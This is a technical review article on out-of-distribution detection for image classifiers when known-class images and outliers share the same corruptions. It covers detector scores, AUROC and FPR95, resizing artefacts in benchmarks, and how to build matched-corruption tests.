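# Out-of-distribution detection when known-class images and outliers carry the same corruptions

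## Unknown-class detection, corruptions and the two kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an image classifier has received a picture of something outside the classes it learned. The classifier assigns one of its labels to every picture, so a separate component, the detector, has to flag the pictures that no label fits.

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs, has ten classes, all animals or vehicles. Suppose a network trained on those classes receives two photographs from a foggy street, one of a dog and one of a house number like those in SVHN (Street View House Numbers), another standard dataset. Dogs are among the ten classes and digits are not, so the detector should accept the dog photograph and flag the house number, and the fog should not affect either decision.

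Researchers call the dog an in-distribution (ID) image and the house number an out-of-distribution (OOD) image. These terms are slightly misleading because they refer to the image's class, and a dog in thick fog may look like nothing in the training distribution. A *known-class image* is a test image, corrupted or not, whose class was among the training classes, and an *outlier* is a test image whose class was not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for comparing detectors, defines an outlier as an image whose true label is outside the set of training labels. In the paper's example, a blurry dog still has the label "dog". The paper also gives a more general definition, under which a distribution is out-of-distribution if it concentrates where the training distribution has almost no probability. Read literally, this definition would make foggy dogs outliers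 whenever the training images were taken in clear weather, a problem the label rule avoids.

The foggy street differs from the training data in two ways, called covariate shift and semantic shift. *Covariate shift* is a change in how images look (noise, blur, weather, style) that leaves their class unchanged. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the distribution of labels given inputs, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. In its example, the training dog sits on grass and the test dog wears a raincoat against a dark background. *Semantic shift* is a change in which classes appear, as when a classifier of dogs and cats receives a fox. The survey's formal condition for semantic shift, any change in $P(Y|X)$, is broader and would also cover old images that acquire new labels, but work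 on outlier detection mostly uses the narrower sense. The foggy dog has only covariate shift, while the foggy house number has both.

Researchers disagree about whether a foggy photo of a dog is an outlier when dogs are a known class. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the 2020 work on the Generalized ODIN detector counted every covariate-shifted image as an outlier. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) keeps such images on the known-class side, because a good model ought to cope with them. Another convention, failure detection, accepts a covariate-shifted image only if the classifier labels it correctly, so a foggy dog that the network labels "cat" should be rejected. This has practical appeal, but it makes the right answer depend on the network under test, whereas under the label rule the dog is a known-class image for every network that learned dogs.

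### How a detector scores an image

A detector computes an outlier score $S(x)$ for each image $x$ and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold. Here, a higher score means the image is more outlier-like. Many papers reverse the sign and call the score confidence, which doesn't change the order of images from most to least outlier-like.

The raw material comes from the classifier. Its last layers turn an image into a list of numbers, the features, and then into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. With the sign turned so that high means outlier, it is

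$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The top probability tends to be lower for outliers than for known-class images that the network classifies correctly, and the method relies only on that tendency. The top probability is a poor measure of confidence in absolute terms. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) built the detector ODIN on this baseline in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and slightly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the top probability. This change tends to raise the top probability more for known-class images than for outliers, which widens the gap between them.

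Softmax also discards information. Take a three-class network that produces logits of 10, 2 and 1 for one image and 5, −3 and −4 for another. The gaps between the logits are identical, so the top probability is 0.9995 both times, although the second image produced much weaker logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, recover the difference with the energy score,

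$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is a constant, here 1. The two images get energies of about −10 and −5, and the second now looks more like an outlier. The link between the scores is exact: the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Known-class images tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so the two terms pull against each other. Liu and colleagues show a real pair, a CIFAR-10 image with a top probability of 1.0 and an SVHN house number with 0.99. Their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

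Anything that lowers all the logits together raises the energy, so high energy for the foggy street image could come from an unfamiliar class or from poor image quality. The formula has no term that separates the two.

Other detectors work on the features and keep a record of the training data for comparison. They are *training-statistics detectors*, and three of them recur in the literature:

- The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, scaled by a covariance matrix that all classes share.
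- The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drops the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest stored training feature.
- ViM, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, finds the directions in which training features mostly vary, measures how much of the test feature falls outside them, and adds a scaled version of that remainder to the energy.

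ViM's published score is a probability, but the sum gives the same ranking. If the training photographs were clear, all three take their reference point from clear images.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers in this field mainly use two summary metrics. Suppose a detector gives five known-class images the scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and five outliers the scores 25, 65, 80, 85 and 95.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random known-class image, so calculating it requires no threshold. There are 25 possible pairs. The outlier at 25 scores higher than two known-class images, the one at 65 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The outlier therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

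*FPR95* is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. A lower value is better. With only five known-class images, the threshold has to accept all of them, since four would be 80%, so the detector accepts every image scoring up to 70. This includes the outliers at 25 and 65, so FPR95 is 40%.

Liang and colleagues use this definition, but FPR95 can also mean something else. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that papers disagree over which class is "positive". If outliers are positive, FPR95 is the share of known-class images that the detector flags while it catches 95% of outliers. In the example, the detector would have to catch all five outliers, the lowest of which scores 25, so it would wrongly flag the known-class images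 at 30, 40 and 70. FPR95 would then be 60% instead of 40% for the same ten scores, whereas AUROC is the same whichever class is positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) distinguishes the two versions of FPR95 with subscripts and notes that papers using one version cite papers using the other without saying which they computed.

FPR95 and AUROC can also rank detectors differently. On a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the outliers, Liu and colleagues found that switching from softmax to energy improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but worsened AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910. A detector with a respectable AUROC can also miss many outliers. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on the same pair of datasets, it reached an AUROC of 0.899, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 51% of the SVHN images.

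### The common corruptions

Photographs of the same object with and without fog would be ideal for studying fog's effect, but they are hard to take. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provided the usual substitute, a set of algorithms that degrade existing images with 15 types of corruption in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions, with what they imitate |
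|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (the discrete nature of light); impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus; frosted glass; motion (a moving camera); zoom (a camera moving fast towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow; frost (ice on a lens or window); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast; elastic transformation (small regions stretch or shrink); pixelation (an enlarged low-resolution image); JPEG compression |

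Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied them to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and named the result ImageNet-C. They released CIFAR-10-C alongside it, and the suffix "-C" is now commonly used for datasets corrupted this way.

Severity levels in ImageNet-C are not comparable across corruption types. Fog often hides an object more thoroughly than a brightness change at the same severity, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging. The corruption algorithms include some randomness, so no two images receive the same fog cloud. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so those with Gaussian noise also have slight compression artefacts.

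The suite was first used to measure how many classification errors a network makes on corrupted images of known classes, without outliers, after training without these corruptions. Researchers later began using it for outlier detection and still do. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply all 15 corruption types at severity 5 to both known-class images and outliers, since a change in the weather affects both. They therefore pair known-class images from CIFAR-100-C with outliers from SVHN-C.

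Corruption causes classification errors and also changes the outlier scores, as *ImageNet-OOD* found for the detectors it ran on ImageNet-C. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) treated motion-blurred CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, and AUROC rose with the severity of the blur. The ten scores from the earlier example show how such changes can affect a test. Suppose, for simplicity, that fog adds 20 points to the score of any foggy image.

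| Images in fog | Threshold for FPR95 | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0.84 | 40% |
| Known-class images only | 90 | 0.68 | 80% |
| Outliers only | 70 | 0.96 | 20% |

Every row uses the same detector and the same ten objects. The second and last rows differ only in which set of photographs was taken on a foggy day, but a reader who saw only the AUROC column would probably conclude that the last row showed a much better detector. Real corruptions do not simply add a constant to every score, and their effect will vary with the detector and the image. But if image condition can change the score at all, a high AUROC could reflect either the detector's sensitivity to unfamiliar classes or a difference in image quality between the two sets.

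## How image quality affects ordinary benchmark results

An ordinary outlier benchmark takes its known-class images from one dataset and its outliers from another. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink larger photographs before using them as outliers. When Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, they released shrunken versions of ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, and both became popular outlier sets for CIFAR-10.

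Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that both sets contained artificial noise from a faulty resizing procedure. To see whether low-level differences of this kind were enough to give the outliers away, they wrote a score that uses no neural network and no information about classes. It starts from an image's total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{N}} \lVert x^{(i)} - x^{(j)} \rVert_2^2,$$

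where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. The smoothness score is the distance between this value and the average over the $M$ training images:

$$S_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \left| \mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m) \right|.$$

A row of four grey pixels with the values 10, 14, 18 and 22 has a total variation of 48, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels (3 × 4²). A noisy version of the row, 10, 20, 12 and 22, has a total variation of 264, and a flat row has 0. If the training average is 50, the three rows score 2, 214 and 50, which are their distances from that average. Both noise and an unusual lack of detail therefore raise the score.

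Tack and colleagues then built new versions of both outlier sets with a correct resizing function. The table gives the AUROC of the smoothness score and of three real detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The first detector is the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. The second uses a network trained without class labels to recognise which rotation and shift an image had undergone. The third is CSI, Tack and colleagues' own detector, which also works without labels here and learns to distinguish each image from its rotated copies.

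| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, fixed | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 0.957 | 0.441 | 0.905 | 0.528 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 0.928 | 0.816 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| CSI | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.933 |

Simple arithmetic on pixels detected outliers better than a trained classifier's softmax probabilities on the original sets, but no better than chance on the fixed sets. The real detectors also did worse on the fixed sets, but by very different amounts. Rotation and shift prediction did better than softmax on both original sets and worse on both fixed ones, so the faulty resizing had affected which detector appeared better.

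A weakness of the comparison is that the fixed sets also contain different photographs. Tack and colleagues drew the new LSUN images from LSUN's training set and the new ImageNet images from a 30-class subset, minus four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Some of the drop in the real detectors' results may therefore come from harder subjects.

Correct resizing also doesn't remove every low-level difference between two datasets. The smoothness score reached an AUROC of 0.859 on SVHN, probably because close-ups of house numbers contain large plain areas. It reached only 0.521 on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 other classes.

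### Changing only the resizing method

*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced part of the problem to nearest-neighbour resizing. This method fills each position in the small image with the closest pixel of the large one and discards the rest, which turns fine detail into grain. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, so the result is smoother and looks more like a CIFAR image.

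One experiment measured the effect using CIFAR-10 as the known data and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset drawn from ImageNet, as the outliers. Resizing the same photographs with bilinear instead of nearest-neighbour interpolation lowered the AUROC of all four detectors. ODIN dropped from 0.973 to 0.883 and from first place to last. The share of outliers it accepted at the FPR95 threshold rose from 14.3% to 49.9%. For the energy score, FPR95 doubled from 22.8% to 45.6%.

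Resizing explains only part of the gap between the old benchmark and the new one. Yang and colleagues first replaced the Tiny-ImageNet test photographs with the validation photographs from the same dataset, without changing the resizing. This raised ODIN's FPR95 from 0.46% to 14.3%. For MCD, a method that trains two classifiers to disagree on example outliers, FPR95 rose from 0.01% to 59.1%, and switching to bilinear resizing then added only 2.4 points. MCD's near-perfect result seems to have depended on something other than resizing in the original test images. Yang and colleagues then moved the Tiny-ImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes into the known-class set, which changed AUROC by at most 0.005.

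*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) reports the best-controlled experiment on resizing. They shrank the same 10,000 LSUN test photographs, which served as outliers, in four ways with one software library, and kept the networks and known-class images fixed. They compared softmax and energy with two other detectors. The Gram-matrix detector checks whether features inside the network occur together as they did on the training data. Anchoring, their own method, presents the test image to the network relative to several random training images and measures how much the predictions vary. The table gives each detector's FPR95 on the LSUN images.

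| Detector | CIFAR-10, nearest | CIFAR-10, bilinear | CIFAR-100, nearest | CIFAR-100, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 41.5% | 47.8% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 38.7% | 78.1% |
| Anchoring | 7.1% | 13.0% | 51.1% | 75.4% |

The other two resizing methods, bicubic and Lanczos, also average over neighbouring pixels, and their results were within four percentage points of the bilinear ones.

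With CIFAR-10 as the known data and nearest-neighbour resizing, the Gram-matrix detector looks close to perfect. With bilinear resizing, it misses almost half the outliers, and its AUROC of 0.907 is below the 0.916 of plain softmax. This is probably because the detector also uses early layers of the network, which respond to fine texture. On CIFAR-100, energy looks much better than softmax under nearest-neighbour resizing but worse under bilinear. Softmax and anchoring on CIFAR-10 each got worse by only about six points, so the size of the effect varies too much for a single correction to convert old results into new ones.

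### Low-level statistics with MNIST as the known data

The smoothness score used raw pixels. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a similar result for a score from the very first layer of a network, with the handwritten digits of MNIST as the known data. That layer produces a set of feature maps, called channels, each of which records where a simple pattern such as an edge occurs in the image. For every channel $c$, with a value $z_{c,h,w}$ at each position of an $H \times W$ map, the score uses only the mean and the standard deviation:

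$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} (z_{c,h,w} - \mu_c)^2}.$$

Shuffling the positions in the map leaves both numbers unchanged. They describe contrast and texture but not the arrangement of strokes that makes a digit a 3 or an 8. The method fits a mixture of three Gaussians to these statistics on the training images and treats a test image with low probability under this mixture as an outlier.

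On the ordinary benchmark, this score reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all six outlier sets. These sets include colour photographs, which look nothing like MNIST, but also notMNIST, a set of letters in a similar format. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.888 on notMNIST.

SEM, the detector the paper proposes, is designed to ignore style. It subtracts the log-probability of the first-layer statistics from the log-probability of the network's final features, assuming that content and style vary independently. This hurt its performance on the ordinary benchmark. With photographs of textures as the outliers, SEM scored 0.773 and softmax scored 0.993.

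The results changed when the known-class images also included digits in other styles, from SVHN (house numbers) and USPS (handwritten digits from American mail). These images count as known because the training classes are the ten digits. The first-layer statistics alone now averaged 0.703 on the near outliers and 0.726 on the far ones. On notMNIST, softmax fell from 0.888 to 0.325, well below chance, so it usually scored a letter as more familiar than a digit. SEM scored 0.967 on the same set.

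MNIST is an extreme case because its images are so uniform that almost any other dataset differs from them in contrast or texture. So the result doesn't show that first-layer statistics would be enough on a benchmark of natural photographs.

### Degraded images compared with new classes

Other tests measure a detector's response to image quality without using new classes. Tack and colleagues trained networks on single CIFAR-10 classes and measured how well a detector separated ordinary images from degraded copies. The AUROC was 0.744 for Gaussian noise and 0.760 for Gaussian blur. Anirudh and Thiagarajan made the same comparison with ImageNet photographs and copies with Gaussian blur at severity 5. The AUROC was 0.934 for an ordinary network and 0.991 with anchoring.

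Under the label rule, all of these are known-class images, so a detector of unknown classes should score about 0.5. Anirudh and Thiagarajan count the 0.991 as a success because they treat the blurred photographs as outliers, though in the same paper they regard the grain from resizing as a flaw in the benchmark.

These experiments show that image quality affects the scores, but not how large its effect is compared with that of a new class. To compare the two, *ImageNet-OOD* built an outlier set that differs from ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes in content but as little as possible in appearance. The set contains 31,807 images from 637 other classes in the full ImageNet collection, where all images were collected through the same process. For covariate shift, the paper used three sets of known-class images: ImageNet-C's corrupted photographs, ImageNet-Sketch's drawings, and ImageNet-R's artistic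 renditions, such as paintings and cartoons.

A direct comparison between the outliers and ImageNet-R would be unfair if one set were simply further from the training data. The paper therefore matched them by distance, in three steps:

1. A separate network, which had learned from other photographs without labels, measured how far each image was from its closest ImageNet image.
2. The researchers sorted each set by this distance into 100 groups.
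3. They calculated the AUROC of each group against ordinary ImageNet images, using the outlier scores of a standard classifier.

More distant groups were easier to detect. But at the same distance, recent detectors such as energy and ViM picked out the artistic renditions of known classes more easily than the new classes. From results across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the paper concludes that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Recent detectors were more prone to this than the old softmax baseline, and they improved very little on that baseline when the outliers were the new ImageNet classes.

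The matching depends on which network measured the distances. Two images equally far away in that network's features may not have changed equally for the classifier under test, so the matching is only approximate.

Two further checks avoid this problem. In the first, the researchers zoomed in on a single photograph of an ostrich, chosen as an illustration. The classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the photograph's rank among the ImageNet-OOD images fell towards the outlier end, by 38.4% with ViM and by 39.6% with ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large feature values. In the second, they ran the detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so they have no basis for recognising a new one, yet the detectors still responded strongly to covariate shift. At least part of their response must therefore come from appearance alone.

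### Complexity bias in generative models

Unlike the classifier-based detectors discussed so far, a generative model learns the distribution of the training images and can flag a new image as an outlier if its likelihood is low. This works badly when models trained on CIFAR-10 are tested on SVHN, because they often assign higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Tack and colleagues list published results for two such models, PixelCNN++ and Glow, which both have an AUROC of 0.083 on SVHN, far worse than guessing.

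One explanation is *complexity bias*, the tendency of these models to give simple images a high likelihood. Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood closely follows the size of the image as a compressed PNG file, and proposed a correction. In the results that Tack and colleagues list, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN to 0.929 for PixelCNN++ and 0.950 for Glow. The gains on CIFAR-100 were much smaller, from 0.526 to 0.535 for PixelCNN++ and from 0.582 to 0.736 for Glow. The correction helps most where the two datasets differ in complexity.

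Researchers still disagree about why likelihood fails. Some argue that it mostly reflects low-level features, which many datasets share. Others blame errors in the fitted model. A third, geometric explanation is that an image can have a very high likelihood and still be nothing like a typical example. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, likelihood would be highest where all of them are zero, but almost every sampled image would lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units from that point.

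In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) re-examined typicality and DoSE, two earlier attempts to repair the likelihood, and concluded that both still have biases that come from it. Typicality has the same form as the smoothness score, measuring how far an image's log-likelihood lies from the training average in either direction. DoSE checks several statistics of the model at once.

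Their own method avoids likelihood. It takes a model that turns random noise into images and runs it backwards, from image to noise. For a known-class image, the resulting numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One test checks the shape of their distribution, and another checks for regular patterns among them. The outlier score is whichever result is more extreme relative to a set of known-class images.

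Bomatter and colleagues report that this removes the complexity bias. They also test the method on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and count those as outliers, so removing the bias doesn't make the method tolerant of poor image quality. Their experiments use CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, so they update the evidence on likelihood but don't retest the results for resized LSUN, MNIST or the ImageNet detectors.

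Resizing also affects results for detectors that use generative models. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment with DiffPath, a detector that follows an image's path through a diffusion model. The known-class images were animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, and the outliers were higher-resolution celebrity portraits from CelebA. When the experimenters enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the portraits, which made them blurry, DiffPath reached an AUROC of 0.999. When they shrank the portraits instead, its AUROC was 0.502, about what random guessing would give.

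## How a matched-corruption test is built

DiffPath's result depended on which of two datasets the experimenters had resized. Anyone who tests a detector on corrupted images must similarly choose whether to corrupt the known-class images, the outliers, both sets or neither. The same AUROC can mean something different in each of these four designs.

| Design | Known-class images | Outliers | A high AUROC can mean that | A low AUROC can mean that |
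|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | Unchanged | Unchanged | the detector recognises new classes, or the datasets differ in resizing, compression or texture | the new classes resemble the known ones, or the outliers' appearance makes them look familiar |
| Full-spectrum | Partly or wholly corrupted or restyled | Unchanged | the detector recognises new classes and tolerates the corruption | it misses new classes, or it catches them but also flags corrupted known-class images |
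| Outliers only | Unchanged | Corrupted | the detector recognises new classes, or it merely reacts to the corruption | it misses new classes, and the corruption doesn't give them away |
| Matched | Corrupted | Corrupted in the same way | the detector recognises new classes despite the corruption, or the datasets differ in something that survives it | the corruption has hidden the classes, or it has upset the detector's scores |

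People who build ordinary benchmarks intend both sets to be clean, but they can easily corrupt only the outliers by accident, as happened with the badly resized LSUN images.

In a full-spectrum test, the researcher pools ordinary known-class images with corrupted or restyled ones, leaves the outliers unchanged and computes one AUROC for the whole pool. The earlier test that combined MNIST digits with house numbers and digits from American mail had this form, and OpenOOD v1.5 also includes one. A high AUROC is fairly convincing, because corruption tends to push known-class images towards the outlier end and the detector has to succeed despite that. A low AUROC is harder to interpret, because a detector that misses every new class would do badly, and so would one that catches them all but also flags every corrupted known-class image. A second test on clean images helps to distinguish the two,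 since only the detector that catches new classes should do well there.

In the full-spectrum design, every corrupted image shows a known class, so the corruption is a clue to the right answer. A detector tuned on such a test could learn to accept any blurred image, including an outlier such as a blurred house number. In a matched test, both the known-class images and the outliers are blurred, so blur doesn't help tell them apart.

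### Matched tests since 2023

Two groups built matched tests in 2023. In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) studied models that update themselves on unlabelled test images. They wanted to measure the harm done when such a model learns from its own predictions on unknown classes. They added SVHN images to CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. To TinyImageNet-C they added photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of 2,000 images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They gave the outliers the same type of corruption as the known-class images around them, and called the new sets SVHN-C and ImageNet-O-C. Most of the results are classification errors on the known-class images, and only one table measures how well a score separates those images from the outliers.

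Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023) made detection a main aim in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*. They reasoned that outdoor conditions change gradually, so in their test the severity of each corruption rises from 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the next type begins. They also tested rotation, which is not one of the 15 corruptions, by turning MNIST digits, notMNIST letters and black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs through the same angles. Rotation is an awkward choice for digits because a 6 turned by 174° looks like a 9. This distorts the classification results more than the detection results, since both digits are known classes.

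A year later, Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, reused SVHN-C and ImageNet-O-C and reported AUROC and FPR95 alongside accuracy. They called the corrupted known-class images covariate-shifted ID (csID) and the corrupted outliers covariate-shifted OOD (csOOD). They preferred this design to that of OWTTT, an adaptation method tested with uncorrupted outliers. They argued that unknown objects are likely to undergo the same shift as known ones when a model is in use, and that corrupted known-class images are harder to separate from corrupted outliers than from clean ones.

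The second reason doesn't hold for every detector. In the earlier fog example, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when only the known-class images were foggy. If the outliers were foggy too, every score would rise by the same 20 points and AUROC would return to 0.84. For that detector, the matched test is easier than the full-spectrum one.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues extended the matched design to five outlier sets for each of two benchmarks. Their detector is called DART. The table compares the four constructions.

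| Work | Known-class images | Outliers with the same corruptions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Das and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C | SVHN-C | 5 |
| | TinyImageNet-C | ImageNet-O-C | 5 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C, TinyImageNet-C | 1 to 5 and back |
| | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10-C, TinyImageNet-C | 1 to 5 and back |
| Gao and colleagues | As in Lee, Das and colleagues | As in Lee, Das and colleagues | 5 |
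| Lee, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C | SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN and Textures, all corrupted | 5 |
| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-O, Places, SUN, iNaturalist and Textures, all corrupted | 5 |

Places365, Places, SUN, LSUN and iSUN mostly show scenes such as kitchens and churches. iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and Textures contains close-ups of patterns such as stripes and cracks.

### The steps

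**Choosing the datasets.** The known-class images come from the test set of the dataset the network was trained on, and the outliers come from another dataset. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, for example, are a near pair because both contain everyday objects and animals. CIFAR-100 and SVHN are much less alike, even after both receive the same corruption.

**Removing shared classes.** Some Tiny-ImageNet images show objects from CIFAR-100 classes, so they are not outliers under the label rule. Wu and colleagues removed 2,505 such images when the known classes came from CIFAR-100, and 1,207 when they came from CIFAR-10.

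Suppose a researcher skips this step and a share $p$ of the supposed outliers show known classes. A detector that judges images only by class gives those images the same range of scores as the other known-class images, so it ranks them correctly half the time. The highest AUROC it can reach is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\tfrac{p}{2}.$$

If 10% of the outliers are mislabelled known-class images, the upper limit on AUROC is 0.95. FPR95 also cannot fall below about 9.5%, because the detector rightly accepts 95% of the mislabelled images. Real detectors may lose less than this, and the overlap between Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10 made almost no difference in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

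Class overlaps can be easy to miss in datasets of scenes. CIFAR-100 has classes for bridges and mountains. Lee, Yang and colleagues list bridges among the scenes in LSUN and mountains among those in Places365, and they don't mention removing shared classes when they describe the two datasets. Some of the outliers in those tests may therefore show known classes.

The known-class images and the outliers need the same dimensions, which are 32 × 32 pixels for CIFAR. Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 × 64, so the researcher has to shrink them, preferably with a method that averages neighbouring pixels. SVHN images are already the right size.

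Each corruption type and severity in the known-class images should have an outlier set with the same type and severity. CIFAR-100-C is available ready-made, but researchers usually have to make the corrupted outliers themselves. Lee, Das and colleagues did this with Hendrycks and Dietterich's official code.

**Mixing.** All the papers in the table except Wu and colleagues' describe batches with equal numbers of known-class images and outliers. The proportion of outliers has no effect on the scores of a detector that scores each image separately and never changes, but it does affect what detectors and models learn if they learn from the test images.

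The researcher computes an outlier score for every image and then calculates AUROC and FPR95. The FPR95 threshold depends on the corrupted known-class images, so it changes with each corruption.

The researcher also has to decide how to count known-class images that the network misclassifies. The label rule keeps them on the known-class side, but Lee, Das and colleagues treated only correctly classified images as ones to accept. They computed AUROC once with the misclassified images among those to reject and once with them left out. On CIFAR-100-C and SVHN-C, the maximum softmax probability of an adapted model scored 0.607 with the misclassified images included and 0.561 with them left out, and the label rule would give a third figure.

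**Averaging.** Let $K_c$ be the known-class images with corruption $c$ and $O_c$ the outliers with the same corruption. The usual summary is the mean over the 15 types,

$$\overline{\mathrm{AUROC}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{AUROC}(K_c, O_c).$$

With five outlier sets, this makes 75 separate AUROCs for each detector on each benchmark. Each one compares known-class images only with outliers that have the same type of corruption. If the researcher pools the corruptions first, AUROC also compares snowy known-class images with JPEG-compressed outliers.

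In a separate experiment, Lee, Yang and colleagues deliberately used batches that mixed several corruptions. ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.835 when the batches combined Gaussian noise and snow, but 0.974 when they combined snow and JPEG compression. An average over all 15 corruption types can hide differences this large.

### Choices that undo the match

Two image sets labeled "Gaussian noise, severity 5" can contain very different amounts of noise. One cause is resizing images after corrupting them. Suppose the known-class images are 64 × 64 pixels and the outliers are 256 × 256. The researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 40 brightness levels to both sets, then shrinks the outliers to 64 × 64 by averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels. Averaging 16 independent noise values divides the standard deviation by √16, so it falls to 10 levels in the outliers but stays at 40 in the known-class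 images.

Shrinking also weakens other corruptions. A blur eight pixels wide becomes two pixels wide, and the 8 × 8 blocks left by JPEG compression shrink to 2 × 2. The known-class images are then more degraded than the outliers, as in a full-spectrum test. Resizing before corrupting avoids this problem. Lee, Das and colleagues report that they resized the ImageNet-O images to 64 × 64, but not whether this was before or after corrupting them.

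Even when the steps are done in the right order, the corruption settings may suit images of another size. A ten-pixel motion blur covers less than 5% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but 31% of the width of a CIFAR image. If a researcher downloads CIFAR-100-C and then corrupts the outliers with settings meant for large photographs, the two sets will have different amounts of blur even though both are labelled severity 5. It is safer to take clean versions of both sets at their final size and run them through the same script. The researcher can then check the new known-class images against the published corrupted ones.

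The known-class images and outliers may also differ in compression or resizing flaws that aren't part of the test. Outliers passed directly from the corruption code to the network lack the light JPEG compression of the ImageNet-C files, but saving both sets in the same format would fix this. Flaws from earlier resizing are harder to remove. Lee, Yang and colleagues use LSUN images resized to 32 × 32, as is common in CIFAR benchmarks. If these are the files that Liang and colleagues released, they already contained resizing noise before fog or snow was added. Heavy corruption may hide some of that noise, but applying the same corruption to CIFAR-100 images doesn't add the resizing noise to them.

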